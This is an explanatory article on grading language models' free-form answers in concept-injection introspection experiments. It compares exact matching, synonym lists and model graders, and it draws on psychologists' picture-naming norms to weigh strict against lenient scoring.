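# Grading free-form concept naming in introspection experiments on language models

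## How a model is asked to name an injected concept

Concept injection is a technique for testing whether a language model can report on its own internal state. A researcher takes a pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, such as "bread" or "secrecy", and adds it to the model's activity while asking whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can check the answer against it. This check isn't available in ordinary conversation, where a model trained on many human descriptions of inner life can produce a fluent account of its own "thoughts" whether or not the account matches anything inside it.

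The model answers in its own words, so a person or program must decide whether the answer names the injected concept. Methods range from searching for the exact word to using a second language model as a judge, and they do not always give the same result.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set out the protocol that most later studies copy. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, first ran the experiment on the company's Claude models in late 2025.

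### Making and adding a concept vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (62 in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google that appears in several of these studies). Each layer computes new numbers from the list and adds them to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer an activation. The list can also be treated as a vector, which has a direction and a length. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions, so adding a vector that points in the "bread" direction makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Researchers already used this method, called activation steering, to change what models write.

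To find the arrow for a word, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activation on the last token before the reply. That activation holds a good deal that has nothing to do with the word: a user has asked for something, the request wants an explanation, a reply must start. So he recorded the same activation for 100 baseline words ("desks", "gondolas", "laughter" and so on), took the mean and subtracted it:

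v = x(word) − mean of x over the 100 baseline words

Here x(word) is the activation at a chosen layer for the request containing that word. Whatever the requests have in common cancels out, and the remainder, v, is the concept vector. Lindsey then added v to the residual stream at the same layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

h′ = h + a·v

In this formula h is the activation before the injection, h′ the activation after it, and a the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model. The injection starts just before the question and continues through every token of the reply, so the vector also affects the wording of the answer.

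Different papers measure injection strength on different scales. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. The paper therefore scales each vector to length 1 and multiplies it by the length of the activation it is added to, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation.

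The word used in the request becomes the target word, and a grader later marks the model's answer against it. For a few showcase examples, Lindsey instead built vectors by subtracting the activations for two contrasting prompts. One pair contrasted text in capitals with a control prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 described the resulting injection as related to loudness or shouting. Contrasting pairs are hard to standardise because different models may represent different things at different tokens, so he used the single-word method for the systematic experiments. That method also gives every vector exactly one label.

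### The question and a successful reply

In Lindsey's prompt, the speaker is an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the internals of neural networks. The researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activity, and that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and half will be controls. The model's reply, "Ok", is pre-written. The researcher then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

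Without an injection, Opus 4.1 replied that it detected nothing. Lindsey then injected the vector for "constellations" at strength 2, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The model replied that it detected an injected thought and described a sudden awareness of constellations, particularly Orion and the Big Dipper. It added that nothing in the conversation gave a reason to think about star patterns. This reply is easy to grade because the claim of detection comes before the target word and no rival concept appears. The rest of the reply, including a remark that the concept seemed to have been switched on, may be made up. Lindsey treats only the detection and the name as checkable.

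Many failures also contain the target word. After an "ocean" injection, the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. After an "amphitheaters" injection in a later layer, the model began a denial, broke off when the word appeared mid-sentence, then reversed itself and named amphitheaters as the thought. Strong injections can overwhelm the model. After one for "dust", it reported a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. Lindsey counts none of these as successes. A reply must be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept, and the claim must come before the word or along with it.

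### Detection, identification and forced identification

The "constellations" reply contains two separable claims. Detection is the claim that something was injected, whatever the reply says about its content, and identification is the naming of the concept. Detection is easier to grade because the answer is essentially yes or no, and some researchers remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the format. One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) has the model begin with the digit 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection, and only then name the concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ask for a yes or no in one field and a single word for the thought in another.

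Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), give the standard definitions as probabilities:

- The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model claims a detection.
- The false positive rate is the share of control trials on which it does so.
- The introspection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model both claims a detection and names the concept.
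- The forced identification rate is the share of injection trials on which the model names the concept after the researchers have written the claim of detection for it.

Macar and colleagues begin the model's reply with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish the sentence. The model then has to name a concept even if it would otherwise have denied detecting one, so the test measures naming separately from willingness to report a detection. The grader can also find the name much more easily than in a rambling reply. However, a correct answer is weaker evidence of introspection, because the injected vector pushes the model toward the target word anyway. Macar and colleagues find it unsurprising that a model with a "bread" direction added in a late layer can output "bread".

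One of their results shows why the rates need separating. They suspected that training had taught Gemma-3-27B to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in activation space that drives refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injection trials, and the introspection rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Dividing the introspection rate by the detection rate shows that the model gave the right name in about 43% of its detections before the change and about 38% after. The fivefold gain in the introspection rate therefore came from more claims of detection, with naming no better than before.

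### Lindsey's result

Lindsey's main experiment used 50 randomly chosen target words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy", "algorithms" and "milk". For each combination of model, layer and strength, he ran 50 trials, drawing concept vectors at random from the list and sampling 100 tokens of reply. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all the conditions for success on about 20% of trials. On 100 control trials, the models Anthropic had released to the public never claimed to detect an injected thought. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often did.

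The 20% is the rate at which the model both detected the injected concept and identified it. It rests on ten successes in 50 trials, so a grader who judged three replies differently would move it by six percentage points. It also comes from the best setting in a sweep over many layers and strengths, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true rate. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the setting on 50 concepts and testing it on 100 others. Their success rate for Gemma-3-27B fell from 38% to 33%, which suggests that the overstatement is real but modest. The control result is more reliable because it requires no judgement about names, though zero false positives in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

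### Models tested since 2025

Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, and Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Injection requires access to a model's internals, so researchers outside the large companies have worked on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), and expanded the list of concepts from 50 to 821. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and showed them a blank grey image during the basic test.

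| Model | Study | Claims a detection | Also names the concept | Claims a detection without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 28.0% | 6.0% | 0 of 51 |
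| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |

The naming rate is lower than the detection rate in every row, and close to zero in the last. Comparisons between the two studies need some care. The figures for Qwen3-235B and Llama are the highest at any layer, and for Qwen3-235B, detection and naming peak at different layers. Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled and off-topic replies, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count malformed replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also used a language model as the grader, whereas for the other three models, a reply counted as naming the concept only if it contained the literal target word and did not report the concept as something visible in the image.

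Of the 4,733 wrong names that Qwen3-235B gave, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" is a default guess, meaning a word that a model tends to name regardless of the injected concept.

Other recent work doesn't ask the model to name the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps Lindsey's vectors but asks the model which of ten positions in the text received the injection. Random guessing is therefore right 10% of the time, and graders don't have to interpret a word. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also scores its tests against a known chance rate. Across six models from the Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 families, it found that introspective ability appears at around two to three billion parameters and generally grows with size.

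Shiller (December 2026) reran the published set-ups on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and called the current results "fairly messy". He also observed that only the leading companies can test the models most likely to be able to introspect.

### The grading problem

When a study asks the model to name the injected concept, a grader compares the answer with the target word and marks it right or wrong. The grader can be a rule, a program, a model or a person. The target is one word, but the answer may be a paragraph with several candidate names, some of them hedged. When Lindsey injected "poetry", Opus 4.1 replied that the thought seemed to concern language itself, or perhaps poetry. For "secrecy", it offered concealment, hiddenness or privacy, and never used the target word. Such cases probably matter most for abstract nouns like "justice" and "betrayal", because many other words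 are close to them in meaning. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was most successful on abstract nouns.

A grader makes a false accept when it marks a wrong name right, which raises the measured identification rate. For example, a loose rule might accept "paper" for an injected "origami". It makes a false reject when it marks a right name wrong, as when a rule that matches only the string "phones" rejects "telephone", and this lowers the rate. A false positive is a different error, in which the model claims to detect a concept on a trial with no injection. Control trials measure false positives but don't test how the grader judges names, so a study can have no false positives in hundreds of control trials and still report a very inaccurate identification rate.

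## What counts as naming the right concept

Injection studies do not share a standard for what counts as the right name, and researchers need one to call a verdict a false accept or a false reject. Lindsey's grading prompt allowed the judge to accept the injected word or "a closely related concept", without defining how close it had to be. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote a more explicit rule for the person who checked their automatic graders. A synonym, a plural or a more specific kind of thing (such as "poodle" for "dog") counted as the same concept, while a broader category (such as "animal"), part, property or association counted only as related.

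### Relations between an answer and the target

An answer can relate to the target word in at least eight ways. The table applies the rule above to each and compares the results with the codes used in picture naming, where a person sees a picture and says what it shows. In *LeCoder*, Hu, DuVal and colleagues (2026) built these codes into a program that classifies the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage.

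| Relation | Target → answer | Rule for injected concepts | Code in picture naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected form | cactus → cacti | same concept | correct |
| Synonym | television → TV | same concept | correct |
| Broader term | dog → animal | related only | "hypernym" |
| Narrower term | dog → Doberman | same concept | "hyponym" |
| Sibling in the same category | cat → dog | related only | semantic error |
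| Associate | dog → loyalty | related only | semantic error, if close enough |
| Opposite | peace → war | related only | semantic error, if close enough |
| Description without a name | umbrella → a thing that keeps off rain | not covered | set aside |

These relations come in degrees. Hu and colleagues point out that most people would call cats and dogs related, but whales and parrots are a harder case, although both are animals. They consider it virtually impossible to fix a cutoff for all such pairs in advance. Broader terms have the same problem. "Animal" is a broader term for a dog, but so is "organism", which also covers flowers and every other living thing. Two graders who accept related answers will often draw the line in different places.

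### Eight test answers

Eight answers illustrate the choices a grader faces. Four come from Lindsey's experiments with Claude Opus 4.1, and the other four are constructed examples with target words from Lindsey's main list of 50. In each constructed example, the model first claims a detection, so only the name is in doubt.

| Target | Answer | Relation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | concealment, hiddenness or privacy | near-synonyms | Lindsey |
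| all caps | loudness or shouting | associates | Lindsey |
| poetry | language itself, or perhaps poetry | broader term, then the target word | Lindsey |
| ocean | denies an injection, then mentions a calm ocean | target word without a detection | Lindsey |
| lightning | weather | broader term | constructed |
| cameras | phones | sibling | constructed |
| peace | war | opposite | constructed |
| trees | apple | associate, and a common default guess | constructed |

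"Ocean" is the easiest to grade: without a claim of detection it fails, whatever standard the grader applies to names.

Whether the "poetry" reply is correct depends on which part of it the grader scores. In the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test in which people with aphasia name 175 drawings, graders score the first full attempt at a name. By that rule, the model's answer is "language itself", which is too broad. A grader who accepts any mention of the target would mark the reply correct, but would also reward a model for listing many candidates.

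"All caps" is unusual because the researcher had no single target word. The vector came from a contrasting pair of prompts, and "all caps" is Lindsey's description of how they differ. People often type in capitals to shout, so that difference may well include loudness. If so, the model described part of what the researcher injected, and the label is incomplete.

### The argument for leniency

The argument for accepting related names is that the researcher injects a vector, which in Gemma-3-27B is a list of 5,376 numbers. The word "secrecy" appears nowhere in the prompt that the model answers. A report would therefore be accurate if it described the vector, whether or not it contained the word.

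The word is only a label for the vector, and researchers can make different vectors for the same word. Lindsey takes the vector for "secrecy" from the point where the model is about to explain secrecy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) instead averages the activations on the word itself in a sentence of the form "Here is a word: secrecy", then subtracts the same average for 99 other words. Both results could be called the secrecy vector, but Lindsey's may contain more of what an explanation would mention.

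Vectors with the same label can also point in very different directions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a single vector that taught a model that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for London. This vector had very little similarity to the simple difference between the activations for "London" and for the codename, and training again from another random start gave yet another direction. Adding the simple difference in early layers also worked well, so quite different vectors had the same effect.

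A vector may also carry meanings that its label leaves out, a limitation Lindsey acknowledges in his own study. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) studied vectors made by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another, and split them into several distinct concepts. A vector for "unsafe" replies, for example, contained components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour. Their vectors came from thousands of varied texts, so they probably mix more concepts than a vector made from one word. But the single-word method still subtracts only what the target shares with the average of other words, so anything else that sets the request about secrecy apart remains in the vector.

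If the vector represents more than the concept it is labeled with, a related name may describe it as well as the label does. An explanation of secrecy, for example, would almost certainly mention concealment and probably privacy. A grader who accepts only the word "secrecy" may reject an accurate report of the vector's content.

This argument shows that a related name could be right, but not which ones are. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the vectors, for example by building a second vector for "concealment" and computing its cosine similarity with the first. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the similarity of every pair among 500 concept vectors. The average is 0.03, so a typical pair has almost nothing in common, but the standard deviation is 0.28. If the values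 follow a roughly normal distribution, about 2,800 of the 124,750 pairs have a similarity above 0.59. A model that confuses two concepts from such a pair makes a smaller mistake than one that answers "milk" for "trumpets".

If researchers ignored the label altogether, they would have nothing to grade against. Lindsey came close to this when he injected sign-reversed concept vectors and random vectors. Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed them and offered names such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". We can't tell whether those names were wrong because nobody knows what the vectors mean. Lindsey suspects the model made the names up.

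### The argument for strictness

A name is evidence about the injected concept only if the model would have withheld it when the researcher injected something else. Lindsey builds this into his definition of introspection under the name "grounding": if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. The strength of the evidence can be written as a ratio:

strength = P(name | target injected) / P(name | another concept injected)

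P(name | target injected) is the probability that the model gives the name on trials with the target, and the denominator is the same probability on trials with other concepts. A ratio of 1 means that the name carries no information about whether the researcher injected the target.

This ratio can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model named "programming" on 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but also on an average of 43.0% of trials that injected something else, a ratio of only about 2.3. It named "love" on 38.9% of love trials, which was 8.1 times as often as on other trials. A correct "love" is therefore much better evidence than a correct "programming".

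Broad names tend to have low ratios because they suit many targets. A model prone to vague answers might output "nature" for oceans, deserts, caverns, volcanoes and trees, all of which are on Lindsey's list. A grader who accepts broader terms would mark all five answers correct, even though the model hadn't distinguished between the targets. Default guesses cause a similar problem, because if a model always outputs "apple", a grader who accepts associated concepts would mark it correct whenever the target was a plant or a food.

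These points are reasons not to accept every related name, but they don't justify requiring the exact word. "Programming" was the exact word and was still weak evidence. "Concealment, hiddenness or privacy" doesn't contain the exact word, but a model would be very unlikely to say it after an injection of "milk". A strict grader rejects this answer even though it meets the requirement behind the case for strictness.

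### Picking out the target from the alternatives

Both arguments lead to the same test, which is how well the answer distinguishes the target from the other concepts the researcher might have injected. The answer given for "secrecy" does this well, because the closest alternatives among Lindsey's 50 words are probably "masquerades" and "illusions", and neither has much to do with privacy.

It is less clear whether "weather" should count as correct for "lightning", because the list also contains "snow" and "frosts". Suppose all 50 targets are equally likely and the model says "weather" only for those three. The answer then narrows the possibilities from 50 to three, which leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing the target. That is informative, but a grader who marks "weather" correct on all three trials gives the model credit for distinguishing three concepts that it has not told apart.

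If "lightning" replaced one word on Lindsey's separate list of concrete nouns, which includes hats, radios, trains and pencils, it would be the only weather word there. The answer "weather" would then point to a single target, and a lenient grader would have good reason to accept it. If the list were instead lightning, snow, frost, fog and rain, "weather" would rule out nothing. The injected vector and the model's answer are the same in all three cases, and only the alternatives differ. So two studies that accept broader terms can report different identification rates for equally good answers just because their word lists differ.

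In real scoring, too, whether an answer counts as a match can depend on the other concepts in the study. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count an answer as a match when a computer measure of meaning places it closer to the target than to any of the other 149 concepts in their study. All 150 are things that can appear in a picture, and "loyalty" counts as "dog" because no other object is closer. But "loyalty" is one of the abstract nouns that Lindsey tested, so in an experiment that combined the two lists, it would name a different target. Other researchers apply the test more directly by asking a grader to choose the target from a list that includes decoys.

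"Phones" is a wrong answer for "cameras" on Lindsey's main list because "phones" is another target. If "phones" were not on the list, a reader might well match the answer to "cameras", and the grader would have to decide whether to accept a closely related concept.

Answering "war" when the injected concept is "peace" shows a limit of the test. "Peace" is arguably the nearest neighbour of "war" among Lindsey's 50 main words, so the answer could pick out the target quite well, but it is still a false description of a thought about peace. Lindsey's definition of introspection requires accuracy as well as grounding, and picking out the target addresses only grounding. A researcher could reasonably count "war" when testing whether the answer carries information about the injected concept, but should reject it when testing whether the model's report is true. On the list of abstract nouns, "war"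 fits "conflict" better than "peace", so it does not pick out the target.

To grade the answer "apple", the grader needs to know what the model says on other trials as well as what the word means. A reader who knows only Lindsey's list might choose "trees" as the best match, with "vegetables" as a rival. Lederman and Mahowald found that some models say "apple" after many different injections, so that answer from such a model is almost no evidence that "trees" was injected.

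### How psychologists score open answers

Psychologists who ask people to name pictures have dealt with these problems for decades. Their basic measure is name agreement, which *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement* describes as the highest percentage of participants who produce the same label for a picture. In *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English*, van Hoef, Lynott and Connell (2024) collected names from 60 British participants and found an average agreement of 66%. Even though participants could see the object, about a third of responses differed from the most common name. Some of these were mistakes, but many were alternatives such as "sofa", "couch" and "settee". Strict grading against one word would reject many good answers from people, and there is no reason to expect models to do better with a concept that isn't visible.

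Name agreement ignores how the remaining answers are distributed, so psychologists also report the H statistic:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave the i-th name. H is 0 when everyone gives the same name and 1 when people split evenly between two names. H averaged 1.38 in the British norms, which is what about 2.6 equally common names would produce.

Much of the disagreement is about how specific to be. For one photograph in *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement*, only 51% of people answered "chair". The others said "desk chair", "office chair" or something similar, so everyone agreed on the noun. Scoring rules for such answers vary. *Presenting new stimuli to study emotion* counts "winter gloves" as "gloves". The Dutch norms in *Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)* merge plurals and diminutives with the basic word and ignore colours, but treat "plastic cup"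 as a separate name because it picks out a type of cup.

Scorers disagree even more about broader terms. The Mandarin norms in *Psycholinguistic norms for the dominant and secondary names* count both broader terms and names for a part of the object as correct. *Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation (tACS) for patients with Post-Stroke Anomia*, a study of people who have trouble finding words after a stroke, codes both broader and narrower terms as semantic errors. Much of the difference is probably due to the purpose of the testing, since norms record what people call things, while a clinician wants to know whether a patient can retrieve a particular word.

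Whether a description should count also depends on the purpose of the test. *The Nature of Lexical-Semantic Access in Bilingual Aphasia* codes talking around a word as an error, which makes sense in a test of word retrieval. But a description can identify a concept. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people for short personal definitions and converted these into vectors that represent sentence meaning. The definitions still grouped by concept after the researchers removed the target word. Injection experiments test whether a model can report a concept, so a description that clearly fits only the target should count.

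Earlier research reviewed by Durstewitz and Buehler found that people agree most about everyday categories such as "apple" and less about broad ones such as "fruit". It also found that people's understanding of a concept varies more as the concept becomes more abstract. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, so its highest success rate is on the words for which it is least clear what counts as a right name.

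One remedy is to choose target words that have no common synonyms. In *Associative Agreement as a Predictor of Naming Ability in Alzheimer's Disease*, the researchers selected pictures this way, and only 4 to 5% of correct answers differed from the expected word, compared with 13% for unselected pictures. Injection researchers could screen their targets the same way, but excluding words like "secrecy" would leave fewer of the abstract concepts that models seem to name best.

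Another option is to report more than one score. In the Kannada norms in *Naming in a multilingual context*, 80% of responses to a picture of an accordion were "harmonium", a different instrument, and 17% were correct. If the scorer excludes incorrect names, H is 0 and agreement looks perfect. The researchers therefore report H both with and without incorrect names, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

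Free recall is closer to the injection task, because people describe a remembered scene in their own words and may mention many things. Researchers can score the descriptions with a codebook, a list of the concepts in the scene. In one codebook, "kitty" counts as a mention of "cat", but "furry animal" does not, because it could refer to any animal. The match has to be specific enough that a human scorer would agree with it. This applies the test of picking out the target to each item in the codebook. Unlike a researcher who doubts the label on a concept vector, a scorer who doubts a codebook entry can check it against the photograph.

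## Exact matching and synonym lists

The simplest grader is a short program that searches a reply for the target word. A typical one works in four steps:

1. It converts the reply and the target word to lower case, so that "Dust" matches "dust".
2. It removes punctuation and formatting, such as the asterisks Claude Opus 4.1 often puts around a name to make it bold.
3. It reduces each word to a stem by cutting off common endings, so that "cameras" and "camera" become the same string.
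4. It searches the reply for the target's stem and marks the reply correct if the stem is there.

Researchers use "exact match" for two different rules. Under one, the whole reply must equal the target word, which makes sense only if the researchers ask for a single word. Under the other, often called containment, the target word can appear anywhere in the reply. Free-form replies like those in Lindsey's experiments need some form of containment. They often run to a paragraph or more, so the whole-reply rule would reject even the "constellations" reply.

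Stemming misses some related word forms. The Porter stemmer, a widely used program from 1980, turns "secrecy" into "secreci" but leaves "secret" unchanged, so a model that answers "a secret" gets no credit when the concept is "secrecy". It also misses irregular plurals such as "cacti". A dictionary of inflected forms handles these plurals, but it still doesn't match "secret" to "secrecy" because the two words have separate entries.

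### The eight test answers under exact matching

The table shows the eight test answers graded under two versions of the rule. The first accepts the target word anywhere in the reply. The second also requires the model to claim a detection before it uses the word.

| Target | Answer | Word anywhere | Word after a claim of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | concealment, hiddenness or privacy | reject | reject |
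| all caps | loudness or shouting | reject | reject |
| poetry | language itself, or perhaps poetry | accept | accept |
| ocean | denies an injection, then mentions a calm ocean | accept | reject |
| lightning | weather | reject | reject |
| cameras | phones | reject | reject |
| peace | war | reject | reject |
| trees | apple | reject | reject |

The second version makes one clear mistake, which is to reject the "secrecy" answer. It correctly rejects "weather", "phones" and "apple" because it rejects everything except the target word, and it uses no information about the other targets or the model's habits.

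Exact matching also rejects answers that are more precise than the target. *PoTRE* (2026) gives the example of "Aspergillosis", a type of fungal infection, which fails when the stored answer is "Fungal infection". In an injection experiment, "Doberman" would fail for "dog", although Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count a narrower term as the same concept. Other false rejects in *PoTRE* come from padding such as "The answer is A", which a containment check would accept.

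### How a wrong reply can contain the target word

The "ocean" reply mentions the target without reporting it as an injected thought. In another of Lindsey's examples, the model responded to a strong "vegetables" injection by writing that fruits and vegetables were good for it. A bare search would accept this reply too. Such mentions are much more likely in injection experiments than in ordinary question answering, because the vector pushes the model toward the target word. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 mentioned the injected concept more often as the injection got stronger, even in answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. A bare search therefore partly measures how strongly the vector steers the model's wording.

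Graders confuse mentions with answers in other fields too. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five replies to one question. In each, a model reported finding nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The automated grader accepted all five, but the human graders disputed them.

A search for a string of letters can also find the target inside a longer word, such as "dust" in "industry". Stemming can create more of these false matches. For example, it shortens "trees" to "tree", which is part of "street". Searching only for whole words prevents these errors.

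A long list of guesses may include the target by luck. A model that named ten different words at random from Lindsey's 50 targets would include the right one 20% of the time, about the success rate of Opus 4.1. Models don't see the list, so the real risk is smaller, but replies of 100 tokens leave room for many guesses. Limiting answer length reduces the risk. *SPACE* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) caps answers at 10 tokens when testing whether a model can still name a concept shown in an image.

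Another option is to give partial credit. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader for factual questions that gives about a quarter of the credit to an answer that offers several candidates without choosing one. That seems reasonable for an answer like "language itself, or perhaps poetry", but it would probably also penalise "concealment, hiddenness or privacy", where the three words describe much the same idea.

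Neither exact matching nor a synonym list corrects for default guesses, which Lederman and Mahowald found tend to be common, concrete words. If one of these words is on the target list, even exact matching gives the model full credit for guessing it when the researcher injects that concept.

### Adding conditions to the search

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report injected concepts. The first version of the study, from 2025, covers a single model, DeepSeek-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

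- It contains a phrase that claims a detection, such as "I detect an injected thought".
- It does not negate that claim.
- It contains the target word or a grammatical variant of it.
- The claim of detection comes before the target word.

These conditions would remove most of the accidental mentions in Lindsey's examples, including the "ocean" and "amphitheaters" replies.

However, the conditions can introduce new false rejects, because the program has to recognise every way of claiming a detection. In one of Lindsey's successful examples, Opus 4.1 first reported noticing "something unusual", then named "dust", and wrote "I detect" only at the end. A program that searches for "I detect" but not "I notice" would find the name before the claim and reject the reply. A program that looks for negation anywhere would also reject the "poetry" reply, in which the model wrote that the thought "doesn't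 quite follow" from the conversation. The program should check only for negation of the detection itself.

Such problems rarely arise for the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, because training taught it to answer with a fixed sentence. After a "tornado" injection, for example, it kept repeating "I detect an injected thought about tornado". Fonseca Rivera and Africa report success on 17 of 20 concepts absent from training (85%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 95%). Before training, the model succeeded on 0.4% of all trials. The 85% comes from the best of four injection strengths, so the 70% success rate across all four is a fairer comparison. Both rates are too far above 0.4% for the choice of grader to explain the improvement.

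A longer list of accepted words would not have turned any of the three failures at the best strength into a success. The model answered "lie" for "origami", fell into a repetitive loop for "dinosaur", and did not consistently claim a detection for "crystal". At other strengths it answered "anime" for "origami", which a very lenient grader might accept as another Japanese art form, and "IGN", a video-game website, for "galaxy". Strict grading probably lowered this model's score only a little, because the correct replies in its training data always used the researchers' label and most of the 20 test words are concrete nouns with few synonyms. It would lower the score more for a model that describes a concept in its own words, as Opus 4.1 did with "secrecy".

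### The change of rule in 2026

The March 2026 version of the study covers seven models and changes the grading rule. A program still checks each reply against 13 patterns that indicate a detection and 14 that indicate a denial, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, also grades every reply, and its grade decides the result when available. Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that it can accept near misses such as "affection" for "love", which the 2025 rule would have rejected. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported a detection on 95.5% of injection trials and named the concept on 71.2%. Gemma 2 9B reported fewer detections (90.8%) but named the concept more often (78.2%).

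The new target list may explain the rule change. Of the 121 test concepts, 65 are words from 13 languages other than English, so a search for the exact word would reject "cat" after an injection of the German "Katze". Another 16 are specialised subjects, mostly phrases such as "SQL queries" and "medical terminology", which a model could reasonably describe in several ways. The list also includes "thinking", which a model could easily use in any reply about injected thoughts.

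The 85% from 2025 and the 71.2% from 2026 therefore can't be compared directly. DeepSeek 7B appears in both versions, and its identification rate fell from 85% to 38.9% even though the grader had become more lenient, while its detection rate fell from 95% to 50%. The training data, test concepts and injection strengths also changed, so the grader's effect can't be isolated from these figures. Measuring it would require grading the same replies under both rules.

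Fonseca Rivera and Africa checked 200 replies by hand, half of them classified as detections. Their labels matched the classification for 97% of the detections and 99% of the rest. The errors came from phrases such as "I detect nothing", which contains the words "I detect". They report no similar check on whether the grader accepted the right names.

### Building a synonym list

A researcher who wants to accept "concealment" without handing the decision to a language model can write a list of accepted answers for each target. The program then searches for any word on the list. There are four obvious places to get the words:

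- WordNet, a database of English from Princeton University, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. It puts "secrecy" in one set with "privacy", "privateness" and "concealment", and in another with "secretiveness" and "silence".
- A thesaurus offers more words, but many are only loosely related, because its purpose is to help writers find alternatives.
- Naming norms record what people actually call a thing and how often. They suit "cameras" better than "secrecy", because most of them come from pictures.
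- A language model can write a list for any target in seconds. If it is the model under test, or a close relative, the list may reflect that model's own associations.

The table shows the results of matching six answers against three lists for "secrecy". The first answer comes from Lindsey's experiment and the other five are made up. The short list contains only "secrecy". The medium list adds "secret", "secretiveness", "concealment" and "privacy". The long list adds "hiddenness", "confidentiality", "discretion", "stealth", "silence", "disguise" and "mystery" to the medium list.

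| Answer | 1 word | 5 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| concealment, hiddenness or privacy | false reject | accept | accept |
| a secret | false reject | accept | accept |
| confidentiality | false reject | false reject | accept |
| silence | reject | reject | false accept |
| disguise | reject | reject | false accept |
| mystery | reject | reject | false accept |

The last three answers fail the test of picking out the target. "Silence" fits "peace" at least as well as it fits "secrecy", "disguise" fits "masquerades" better, and "mystery" would suit "caverns" or "illusions". WordNet lists "silence" as a synonym of "secrecy", so even a respected source can supply a bad entry.

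Adding a word to a list can only turn rejections into acceptances. Suppose a researcher adds a word w, and consider the replies that contain w but no other word on the list:

change in false rejects = −(number of these replies that are right)

change in false accepts = +(number of these replies that are wrong)

If wrongly accepting a reply is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a word w belongs on the synonym list when more of the replies accepted only because of w are right than wrong. The first few synonyms usually meet this test easily. Later candidates tend to be rare words that hardly change the score or broad words that also fit other targets. Longer lists also make accidental matches more likely. For instance, a model might call any injected thought "mysterious". If the list for secrecy includes "mystery", a program that reduces both words to the same stem could accept a reply that never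 names secrecy.

### Fixing the list in advance

Researchers should finish the synonym list before they see the replies they will grade. Otherwise they will be tempted to add rejected answers that look reasonable. Each addition raises the score, and nobody is checking for accepted answers that should fail.

Still, listing every valid answer in advance is hard. During development, some answer lists in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models know about the foundations of early literacy, lacked valid synonyms. The researchers noticed because many models consistently gave the same unlisted answer. Injection researchers could look for repeated answers too, but they would have to rule out default guesses, which also recur. A candidate synonym should be common after injections of its target and rare after injections of other concepts.

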